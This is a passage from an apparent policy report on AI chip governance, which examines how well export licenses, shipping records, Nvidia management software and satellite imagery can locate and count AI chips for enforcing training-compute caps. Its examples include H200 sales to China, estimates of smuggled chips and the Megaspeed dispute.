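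These reports still fill a gap because they cover exports that need no license. They are due by the first business day of the following month, so BIS gets the figures promptly. But they don't cover the same company's purchases for a site in Germany, for example. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare those figures with the American reports.

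#### Whether the rule will last

BIS may not be able to keep the whole rule. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale notes that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies significant but contestable. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

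One of the disputed claims could give BIS information about past exports. Under the preamble's interpretation, an existing control has always covered chips that a supplier sent abroad on behalf of a Chinese company, for example when that company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated this control to disclose it voluntarily. If many do, the bureau will learn about large clusters that don't appear in its license files, but companies that expect to win in court have little reason to disclose.

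The November rule also abolished a program that could have produced better records of chip movements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had set up this program, a special authorization for approved data centers abroad. The version of the regulations that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026 required some approved companies to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries and to report plans for data centers in new countries. The treaty draft would require only 14 days' notice, but it would also cover moves within a country. The same rule abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

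### The census fields, document by document

The table shows which of the fields needed for a halt census each document contains. It also has rows for owners and users. "Partial" means a document covers only some cases or gives related information, such as a company's address instead of the site's. The column for China covers applications under the January 2026 policy, and the last column covers the monthly reports under the November rule.

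The exporter's files are marked "partial" for identifiers because some sellers list serial numbers, and for interconnects because a seller that also supplied the switches would have invoices for them. The same files now include the customer checks that the November rule requires. Owners are marked "partial" throughout because the consignee may not own the chips.

| Census field | Application | License | Export filing | Exporter's files | Application for China | Monthly report |
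|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Present |
| Quantity | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Installation site | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Interconnects | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Identifier for each chip | Absent | Absent, unless a condition requires it | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
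| Owner | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Users of the computing power | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Date last seen on site | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

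## How far can a licensed quantity differ from the chips in place?

An export license sets the maximum quantity the exporter may ship. The number of working chips in the buyer's racks can be much lower, and BIS's files account for only part of the difference.

In the invented example, suppose the exporter plans four shipments of 2,000 H100s to Example Cloud and cancels the last one. A year later, the count might look like this:

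| Stage | H100s | Why the number fell | Where the change is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 8,000 | | License |
| Shipped | 6,000 | The exporter canceled one shipment | Export filings |
| Received | 5,600 | A forwarding agent still holds 50 servers | Shipping papers |
| Installed | 4,800 | 100 servers are in boxes, waiting for electricity | Company records |
| Still present | 4,640 | The company sold 20 servers | Sales contract |
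| Still working | 4,600 | 40 chips failed | Repair records |

BIS can explain the first drop by adding up the export filings that cite the license. It would learn about the later drops only if a license condition required reports, the second-hand buyer needed its own license, or officials asked.

Example Cloud has 3,400 fewer working chips than the license allows, but nearly all of the 3,400 could still train a model. The exporter has kept 2,000 or sold them to someone else. Another 1,360 are with the forwarding agent, in boxes, or with the new owner. An authority enforcing a halt would have to find these 3,360 chips and would also want to see the 40 broken ones.

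### H200s for China

Real licenses can differ from deliveries by much more than this. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Together they could buy as many as 750,000 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms, deliveries yet to begin*. The Chinese government was discouraging the purchases because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips.

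Later reports give other totals. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 per company. *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) takes its figure from a committee report.

Deliveries remained far behind. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

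Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. If the reported figures of 900,000 approved and 600,000 in storage are about right, 200,000 or more chips had US approval but never left. This estimate is rough because the approvals may include other models.

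Nvidia's accounts don't fit the report from Hong Kong very well. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian trade article, gives a price of about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, while the 600,000 in storage would cost about $16 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says the $2.4 billion covers more than H200s, so the number of H200s sold would be even smaller. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the number.

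BIS could probably settle the question by adding up export filings. The January 2026 policy requires testing in the United States, so H200s for China leave from there and each shipment should have a filing. Chips sold elsewhere may be harder to trace this way. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from Taiwan to a third country generally has no US export filing, even if the sale needed a license. For those shipments, BIS would have to ask the seller how much of the licensed quantity it had sent.

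### 60,400 chips, or 7,600

Readers can also get a total wrong by mistaking its unit. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that new licenses allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the United Arab Emirates. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. But Microsoft was going to ship GB300s, which are several times faster than A100s, and it didn't say how many.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, uses ratios based on 8-bit speed. They make an A100 equal to about 0.316 H100s and a B200, a close relative of the GB300, equal to about 2.5. If a GB300 counts the same as a B200, it replaces about eight A100s:

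60,400 × 0.316 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 7,600 chips

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) described the same licenses as covering more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which amounts to counting one GB300 for each A100.

| Conversion rule | GB300s | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 for each A100 | 60,400 | 839 |
| By 8-bit speed | 7,600 | 106 |

An inspector who expected 839 racks in the Emirates and found 106 might report a large diversion even though every chip was in place. The figure of 106 is much more plausible, but it isn't exact. GB300s can also compute in a 4-bit format that gives them a larger advantage, and a conversion rule that included this would give a lower chip count. Someone who counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU would get about 15,300 GPUs.

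Microsoft's earlier licenses are even harder to convert. They let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country from a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. That could be anywhere from about 6,800 chips, if nearly all were H100s or H200s, to 21,500, if nearly all were A100s. The Abu Dhabi Media Office added the old and new licensed quantities together as "over 80,000 A100-class chips" and named the three older models but not the GB300. A reader of that statement could look for 80,000 chips when the true number is probably between 14,000 and 29,000.

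The license files probably don't have this problem, because applicants have to state the model and quantity. But foreign governments and international inspectors may have only the public statements.

The word "module" can cause a similar error. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that in December 2025, Nvidia planned to send China 5,000 to 10,000 H200 modules of eight chips each, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips in total.

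### Shipped but not in use

The H200s in Hong Kong have left the United States but haven't reached the data centers they were meant for. The export filings should include them, but filings don't record what happens afterwards in a warehouse or at Chinese customs.

These chips matter to a halt even while they are still in their boxes. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, 600,000 H200s would take about seven weeks to complete 10^27 FLOP, the highest training cap in any of the proposals this report compares. Boxed chips also use no electricity and give off no heat, so inspectors looking for large power users wouldn't find them.

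Some of the chips may never go to mainland China. James reports that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside it. A company such as ByteDance could run its H200s at a data center in another country. Its license would still list the right buyer and perhaps the right quantity, but an inspector who assumed that a Chinese company's chips were in China would look for them in the wrong country.

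### Still present and still working

Owners may have a good financial reason to resell chips after installing them. CNA cites a source who said that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, on the unofficial market in mainland China in late October 2026. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than three times as much. ServerNews put the expected legal price of an eight-chip H200 module at about $214,000. A server contains more than the module, but the difference between the H200 prices is large enough to tempt an owner of a few hundred chips to sell.

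Prosecutors in Taiwan describe a group that used forklifts to smuggle Nvidia's newest systems, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued would be impractical because a full rack weighs nearly two tons. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, they allege that the group sent 74 servers with Blackwell chips to China by sea, by air and by truck from Hong Kong. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* adds that Taiwan's coast guard seized another 56 servers. One of the nine defendants is an Nvidia manager, but the company says it found no sign that he knew of the scheme. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to certify where they will use them and to accept inspections, but given the alleged smuggling, such a certificate is weak evidence that the servers stayed there.

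Chips also wear out. Suppose 2% of Example Cloud's 8,000 H100s fail each year. After three years about 470 would have failed, so false reports of breakdowns could hide a loss like the 480 missing chips in the earlier example.

Warranty replacements cause the opposite error. If the manufacturer replaces all 470 broken chips, it has sent the company 8,470 chips, of which 8,000 work. Some replacements may have come without a new license. If the broken chips stay on site and someone repairs them, the company has more working chips than its license allowed, and the original license file does not show this.

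### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Smugglers often don't need to misuse a license, because they can send chips to a country for which none is required and move them on from there. US prosecutors accuse two people behind ALX Solutions of exporting H100s to China in this way. The company declared more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, but the payments came from China and Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. One $28.4 million shipment was supposedly for a recipient in Singapore whom US officials couldn't find.

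Sales to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand generally needed no license until the BIS rule of November 2026, so license files contain little about chips smuggled through these countries. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies illicit trade, found chips worth $13.4 million on routes through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). Some of the chips went on to Hong Kong. Customs records for a few of the expensive shipments gave no weight or freight cost, so trade data can't fully replace the missing license records.

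#### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000, or about 466,000 physical chips, would be roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. In one, Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to count chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, and found about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It then raised the result to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

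The estimated number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, but it considers rates from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). As a simplified calculation, suppose half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. The total smuggled would then be 564,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 176,000 at 80%, and 1.4 million at 10%. Epoch AI's full model produces nearly the same range for this part of its estimate. Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips, and Epoch AI chose its central value partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud.

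The other calculation starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, with a wider range for 2025, and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000.

The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two sets of evidence share some cases and probably some chips. The allegations are also concentrated, with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a $2.5 billion server case accounting for almost 90% of the 282,000. Without Megaspeed, the total would fall to about 171,000, which is a good reason to be careful even with the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

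#### Nvidia's "insignificant diversion"

An Nvidia spokesperson gave a very different assessment in October 2026, saying that "government and media have found insignificant diversion" (quoted in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*). This statement and Epoch AI's estimate could both be true if the detection rate is low, because the statement covers only diversion that others have found, while most of the estimate is smuggling that Epoch AI assumes nobody has found.

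What counts as "insignificant" also depends on the comparison. By Epoch AI's figures, all the alleged cases together come to a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power, a small share of Nvidia's business. Proven cases are smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, but those chips alone could reach the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days.

In December 2026, Huang told members of Congress under oath that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and didn't deny that it had happened, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it.

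### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and soon became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion. Nobody has established that all of this hardware went to China, although Tom's Hardware treats it as if it did. Nvidia says it has found most of the chips elsewhere, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

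According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. Some may have been on their way to a data center or at a site that the catalog didn't cover. Part of the gap could also come from a difference in units, if one count used dies and the other packages. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the 50,000.

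A US official who visited a Malaysian subsidiary's data center in September 2024 found some of the chips still in boxes, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Officials suspected that these chips might go to China but had no firm evidence. This early inspection was inconclusive because a new data center waiting for electricity would also have chips in boxes.

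Nvidia's account of the chips has changed more than once. The company first said that all the hardware was where it should be, and later that it had identified "substantially" all of it. In the autumn of 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Weeks later he told congressional investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had sent no chips to China, but that he didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Without the number sold, even a careful count of the chips on site can't show whether any are missing.

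The US government hasn't publicly resolved the matter either. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia then put the company on a no-sell list, but the *New York Times* found from shipping records that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation, but the departments' joint statement in November 2026 announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Later that month the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion but presenting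 no evidence that any had occurred.

License files were probably little help to the investigators. Megaspeed's chips were going to Southeast Asian countries that generally required no license at the time, and Nvidia said Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS considers Megaspeed's ownership unresolved. If Megaspeed was acting for Chinese companies, some sales may have needed a license, but they would still be missing from the files because nobody had applied. Commerce had to ask Nvidia what it had sold. If Nvidia's sales records and its catalog of Megaspeed's sites had both listed serial numbers, investigators could have compared the two and identified any missing chips.

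### Which way the errors go

License totals exceed the number of chips in place when exporters don't use their full allowance or when chips break and leave service. The H200 licenses are an extreme case, since Nvidia seems to have left at least 200,000 of the approved chips unshipped. Mistaking A100-equivalents for a count of physical chips also makes a total too high, by a factor of about eight for Microsoft's GB300s.

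License totals are too low when chips arrive without a license, either through smuggling or through lawful sales to countries for which none was required. For China, smuggling may be the larger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, before BIS had approved the first H200 under its new policy. The totals also omit chips that a country makes for itself and some replacements for broken ones. Since errors in opposite directions can cancel out, a plausible total may still be badly wrong about which chips a country has.

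In other cases the license has the right total but the wrong location. If Example Cloud moves 1,000 H100s from North to an unlisted building, or sells them to a company across the border, the 8,000 on its license will still match the number it received. The same is true of the H200s in Hong Kong for as long as they stay in the warehouse. This error is particularly serious for a halt because the missing chips still work. If an exporter left 1,000 chips of its allowance unused, North would have the same shortfall, but export filings could explain it without a search for a hidden site.

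## Can records show which chips form a cluster and how they are connected?

An inspector who has found every chip in a shipment still has to learn which of them can work on the same training run. License records contain almost nothing about this. Nvidia's software can show which chips share a rack, but the inspector can learn how the racks are connected only from the operator's own files or by examining the cables.

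### Links within a rack and between racks

During training, chips divide the work and keep exchanging results. Large systems use NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, to join the chips inside a server or rack, and an Ethernet or InfiniBand network to join the racks.

According to NVIDIA, NVLink provides 130 terabytes per second in total in a GB200 NVL72, a 72-chip rack closely related to the GB300. That is about 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip, or 0.9 in each direction. A chip in a current rack typically also has a network connection of 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second each way, so NVLink is about nine times as fast. In the H100 generation, NVLink usually joined only the eight chips of one server.

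Operators try to keep a job within one NVLink group because, according to NVIDIA, performance "drops sharply" when the job crosses the group's boundary. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, so it has to cross that boundary anyway. The network between racks is slower than NVLink but still fast. The treaty draft treats servers as one set if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, and a single 800-gigabit connection is 32 times faster than that.

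### Ten thousand chips in one place or in a hundred

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 H100s to train a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) up to the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate a correction for every parameter and combine their corrections before starting the next step.

By a standard rule of thumb, each token, or short piece of text, takes six operations per parameter. A batch of 16 million tokens therefore takes:

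6 × 100 billion × 16 million ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run cluster, 10,000 H100s take 2.4 seconds per step and reach the cap after about 104,000 steps, or 2.9 days.

The corrections for the whole model take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a common method of combining them, every server has to send about 400 gigabytes and receive as much. An H100 server with eight 400-gigabit-per-second network connections can send that much in about one second, mostly while its chips are still computing. In a single cluster, the exchange therefore adds little to the three days.

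Now suppose the developer has 100 chips at each of 100 sites, and each site has a 10-gigabit internet connection. Sending 400 gigabytes from a site takes 320 seconds. The chips would compute for 2.4 seconds and then wait more than five minutes, and the run would take almost 13 months. A record that lists 10,000 chips but not how they are grouped could describe either case.

### What a license line implies about grouping

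A license for 7,200 GB300s could cover 100 complete racks of 72 chips each, the size NVIDIA gives for the GB300's NVLink group. It could also cover the same number of chips sold on loose boards, which the buyer decides how to group after delivery. An inspector would need the product description or SKU to tell these sales apart, since the chip model and quantity could be the same.

A rack's product name gives only the largest group of chips that the hardware can connect over NVLink. NVIDIA (2025) explains in a guide to GB200 racks that an administrator can divide the 72 chips into as many as 72 partitions, which can't exchange data with one another over NVLink. The same guide describes a version with two racks of 36 chips, cabled together so that all 72 share NVLink. A halt register should record the largest possible group, because an administrator can change partitions in software after the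 inspector leaves.

The license doesn't show the network between racks in either case. The owner could connect the 100 racks in one hall or put each in a different building. The table shows how long these arrangements would take to reach three of the proposed caps, counting one GB300 as 2.5 H100s.

| Cap (FLOP) | One rack on its own | 100 racks in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 161 days | 1.6 days |
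| 10^25 | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| 10^27 | 440 years | 4.4 years |

Under a cap of 10^24, an authority has to find every rack, regardless of how its owner connects it. The network matters most under a cap of 10^25, because 100 connected racks could exceed that cap soon enough to require an urgent response, while an isolated rack would take much longer.

Purchases of network equipment give some evidence of whether a company's chips form one large cluster. Nvidia's reference design uses 44 core switches for eight racks, so a company that bought 100 racks and a few dozen switches probably hasn't built one large cluster. But it may have bought more switches from another seller, and an invoice doesn't show where the switches were installed.

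### What Nvidia's software reports

Nvidia supplies a management library that operators use to query their chips. Two pages of its documentation, *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t* and *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v4_t*, list fields that would help an inspector group chips.

| Field | What it tells an inspector |
|---|---|
| Chassis serial number | Which rack or enclosure holds the chip |
| Slot number and tray index | Where in the rack the chip's tray is |
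| Host ID and module ID | Which computer in the slot the chip belongs to, and its number there |
| InfiniBand GUID | An identifier that may help match the chip to network records |
| Peer type | What the chip's NVLink connects to, for example whether there is a switch |
| Cluster UUID | Which chips belong to the same NVLink group |
| Clique entries | How the administrator has divided that group |

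A "cluster UUID" identifies an NVLink group, not a whole training cluster. All the chips in an NVL72 rack share one, according to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*. So 100 racks on one network would have 100 different cluster UUIDs, and an inspector who took the name literally would record 100 clusters of 72 chips instead of one cluster of 7,200. If training runs were capped at 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would expect a run to take more than four years to exceed the cap, when it could take 16 days.

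Both the chassis number and the cluster UUID are useful. In the version with two 36-chip racks, the chips would have two chassis numbers but one cluster UUID, so an inspector who looked only at chassis numbers would record two separate groups.

For the network between racks, NVIDIA offers Topograph, an open-source tool that collects data from an operator's machines and maps how racks and switches connect. Operators give the map to scheduling software, which uses it to assign jobs to machines. The map may be the closest existing match for the interconnect field in the treaty draft's register. Honest operators have a good reason to keep the map accurate, because errors slow their own jobs.

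A dishonest operator could unplug the cables between two halls before an inspection and reconnect them the next day. Topograph would then correctly map a temporary arrangement. An inspector should look for spare cables and unused switch ports, and compare the map with older ones. Scheduling logs could also help, since a record of a job running on 7,200 chips last month would be strong evidence that a network connected them.

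The library's readings also don't include a street address, and a chip that is switched off or still in its box gives no reading. The library covers only Nvidia's products, which are about half of the AI chips shipped.

NVIDIA explains that software reads the chassis serial number from a small memory chip on the cable cartridge at the back of the rack, not from the AI chip itself. If a technician moves a tray to another rack, its chips should therefore show the new rack's number, which is what an inspector wants. But someone could presumably move the number by moving the cartridge. An inspector would also need attestation to confirm that a reading came from a genuine chip.

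### From an owner to a building

Outsiders can't query the chips, so they work from company accounts, permits and satellite pictures. The figures given earlier from Koopmanschap and Barten (15.7 million of 20.2 million chips traced to an owner, but only 15% to a building) need correcting.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, which is close to China's share in Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown (1.12 million of the 20.2 million, or 5.5%). A count of physical chips would probably give China a larger share, because Chinese companies have bought many slower models.

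Counting in H100-equivalents instead of physical chips hardly changes the world total, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 20 million either way, but it does change the figures for individual owners. An inspector who expected to find 5 million chips at Google's sites would have the wrong number, because many of its TPUs are slower or faster than an H100.

"Tracing" is also too strong a word for Epoch AI's method, which starts with the chip sellers' revenue and divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft and 13% to Meta. This is reasonable for estimating a company's share, but nobody followed particular chips to the company. Some of the chips may not have reached their owners because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer.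 The estimate for Chinese companies also leaves out smuggled chips.

Ownership data still give an authority a good list of companies to question first. The five largest American owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The 15% figure for buildings is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites when about 15 million had reached customers worldwide. Those sites would make up 12% of the later total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI has since expanded its database, which covered 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*.

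Epoch AI reports that the database's estimated share of the world's AI computing power had risen to 46% by December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Although that interval is wide, coverage is much better than the figure of 15% suggested, and it comes mostly from public documents and commercial satellite images. Governments with access to utility records and company files should be able to cover more.

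In this database, Epoch AI groups buildings into sites. The buildings in a site have the same hardware owner or facility operator and are usually less than 10 kilometers apart, but Epoch AI notes that they "may or may not be networked together", so a site isn't necessarily a single cluster. The largest site, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and its entry could describe one training system or several that run separately.

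Nor are most of the site figures counts of chips. Where a company hasn't disclosed its hardware, Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite pictures and estimates how much power the computers can use. It then infers the likely chip model from what the owner had recently bought. The number of chips follows from:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead covers everything besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and network switches. Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.74 for chips from companies other than Nvidia, so a site with 10 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would have about 5,700 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For this site, that range is about 4,100 to 8,000 chips, even if the chip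 model is identified correctly.

Such an estimate could show that a declared site is far too small for its equipment, but not that 480 of a site's 8,000 chips had left, as in the invented Example Cloud case.

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Epoch AI first learned of most sites in its database from news reports, company announcements or earlier research, and then got the details from satellite pictures. A hidden site would not be announced, so an inspector would have to recognize the building itself. Koopmanschap and Barten expect recognizing sites to become the weakest part of enforcement as caps fall, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

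The evidence that satellites can reliably find sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, is thin. It comes from one project, in which Joshua Clymer tested an automated classifier on satellite pictures. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study doesn't establish the smallest detectable site.

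Cooling equipment is a physical reason for the limit. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents may need only about 2,000 square meters of floor space but a row of large cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building that small with a row of them is conspicuous. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container cooled by common air-conditioning units.

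Even large sites can be hard to identify, so the limit isn't reliable. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI still found Amazon buildings in Mississippi by comparing them with one in Indiana that it had already identified. This method works when a company reuses a design many times, but it would be less useful against a government that put its chips in an old factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

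Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers use power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000. A hidden site of that size would also be hard to distinguish from the millions of other businesses that use as much electricity. The search depends on utility companies sharing their records, which a government hiding the site could prevent.

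A search from outside can at most locate a building. Someone has to enter it or obtain the operator's files to learn how the chips inside are connected.

### Does grouping matter if training works over slow links?

Developers can train a separate copy of the model at each site for hundreds of steps and then exchange only the accumulated changes, instead of combining corrections after every step. If this works well, 100 small sites can behave much like one cluster, and a record of which chips share a building becomes less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make compute caps harder to enforce.

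In the earlier example of 100 sites with 100 H100s each, less frequent exchanges greatly reduce the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table shows these times, assuming the chips stop work during each exchange.

| Exchange between sites | 10-gigabit connections | 1-gigabit connections |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 389 days | 10.6 years |
| Every 100 steps | 6.8 days | 41 days |
| Every 500 steps | 3.7 days | 11 days |

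Separate sites that exchange data every 500 steps over 10-gigabit connections would take less than a day longer than a single cluster, which would take 2.9 days.

These times are based on the number of operations and don't account for the quality of the model. The copies diverge between exchanges, and the developer may need extra training to compensate. The loss depends on the model, the number of sites and the time between exchanges, but it would have to be very large to keep a low cap effective. If the sites needed twice as much computation for the same result, they would finish in a little over a week. Scher and Thiergart assumed a much smaller penalty, a 30% higher cost, in their example of a run across 20 data centers.

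Memory sets a firmer limit on how far a developer can spread the chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. A site with one eight-chip server couldn't hold a full copy of the model. Its owner would have to choose a smaller model, use slower memory or split each copy between sites, which requires much more communication.

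The limit rises with the cap. By a common rule of thumb, a run of 10^27 FLOP would suit a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and one copy would take the memory of nearly 600 H100s. Each exchange would involve more than 11 terabytes per site and take over two and a half hours on a 10-gigabit connection, so the developer would need faster lines or longer gaps between exchanges.

This still offers little protection. A site with 600 H100s uses well under a megawatt, far below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. The 80,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year would fit in about 130 such sites, none of them easy to recognize from above.

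The objection is partly right. Under a cap of 10^24, grouping matters less than it seems to, because a single site with 100 H100s could reach the cap in about 290 days. Connecting 100 of these sites mainly shortens the time available to catch the evader to about a week. Under the higher caps, an evader needs to connect many sites, and a register that listed each building as a separate cluster would not show the connections.

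The treaty draft partly addresses this problem. A 10-gigabit connection between two sites is below the draft's bandwidth limit, but its rule about chips networked for the same job would still cover the chips at both sites. To apply this rule, inspectors would need evidence of the shared job, such as scheduling records or regular bursts of traffic between the sites.

Inspectors could also look for a common buyer. At the H100's release price of about $34,000, the chips for 130 sites would cost $2.7 billion. Purchases on that scale are harder to hide than 130 small buildings, provided that inspectors can match the chips they find to the sales.

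## What identifies a single chip, and how well does the identifier hold?

To match a chip in a rack to a sales record, an inspector needs an identifier that appears in both and that nobody has changed since the sale. Manufacturers print some identifiers on the hardware and store others inside it. Researchers have also begun to tell chips apart by small physical differences.

The table lists the main kinds of identifier, ordered in principle from easiest to hardest to fake. The first two identify equipment that contains chips, and the other three identify the chip itself.

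| Identifier | Who assigns it | What it names | How an inspector reads it | Does the chip need power? | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Maker of the part | A board, server or rack | By eye or with a scanner | No | A server can keep its label with new chips inside |
| Serial number stored on the board | Board maker | A board, which may hold several chips | Software query | Usually | Changes if the board changes |
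| Identifier reported by software | Chip maker | One chip | Software query | Yes | Changes if the chip changes |
| Secret key used for attestation | Chip maker, during manufacture | One chip | Challenge and signed reply | Yes | Changes if the chip changes |
| Fingerprint | Nobody; someone has to measure it | One chip | Test program | Yes | A new chip needs a new measurement |

### Labels and serial numbers

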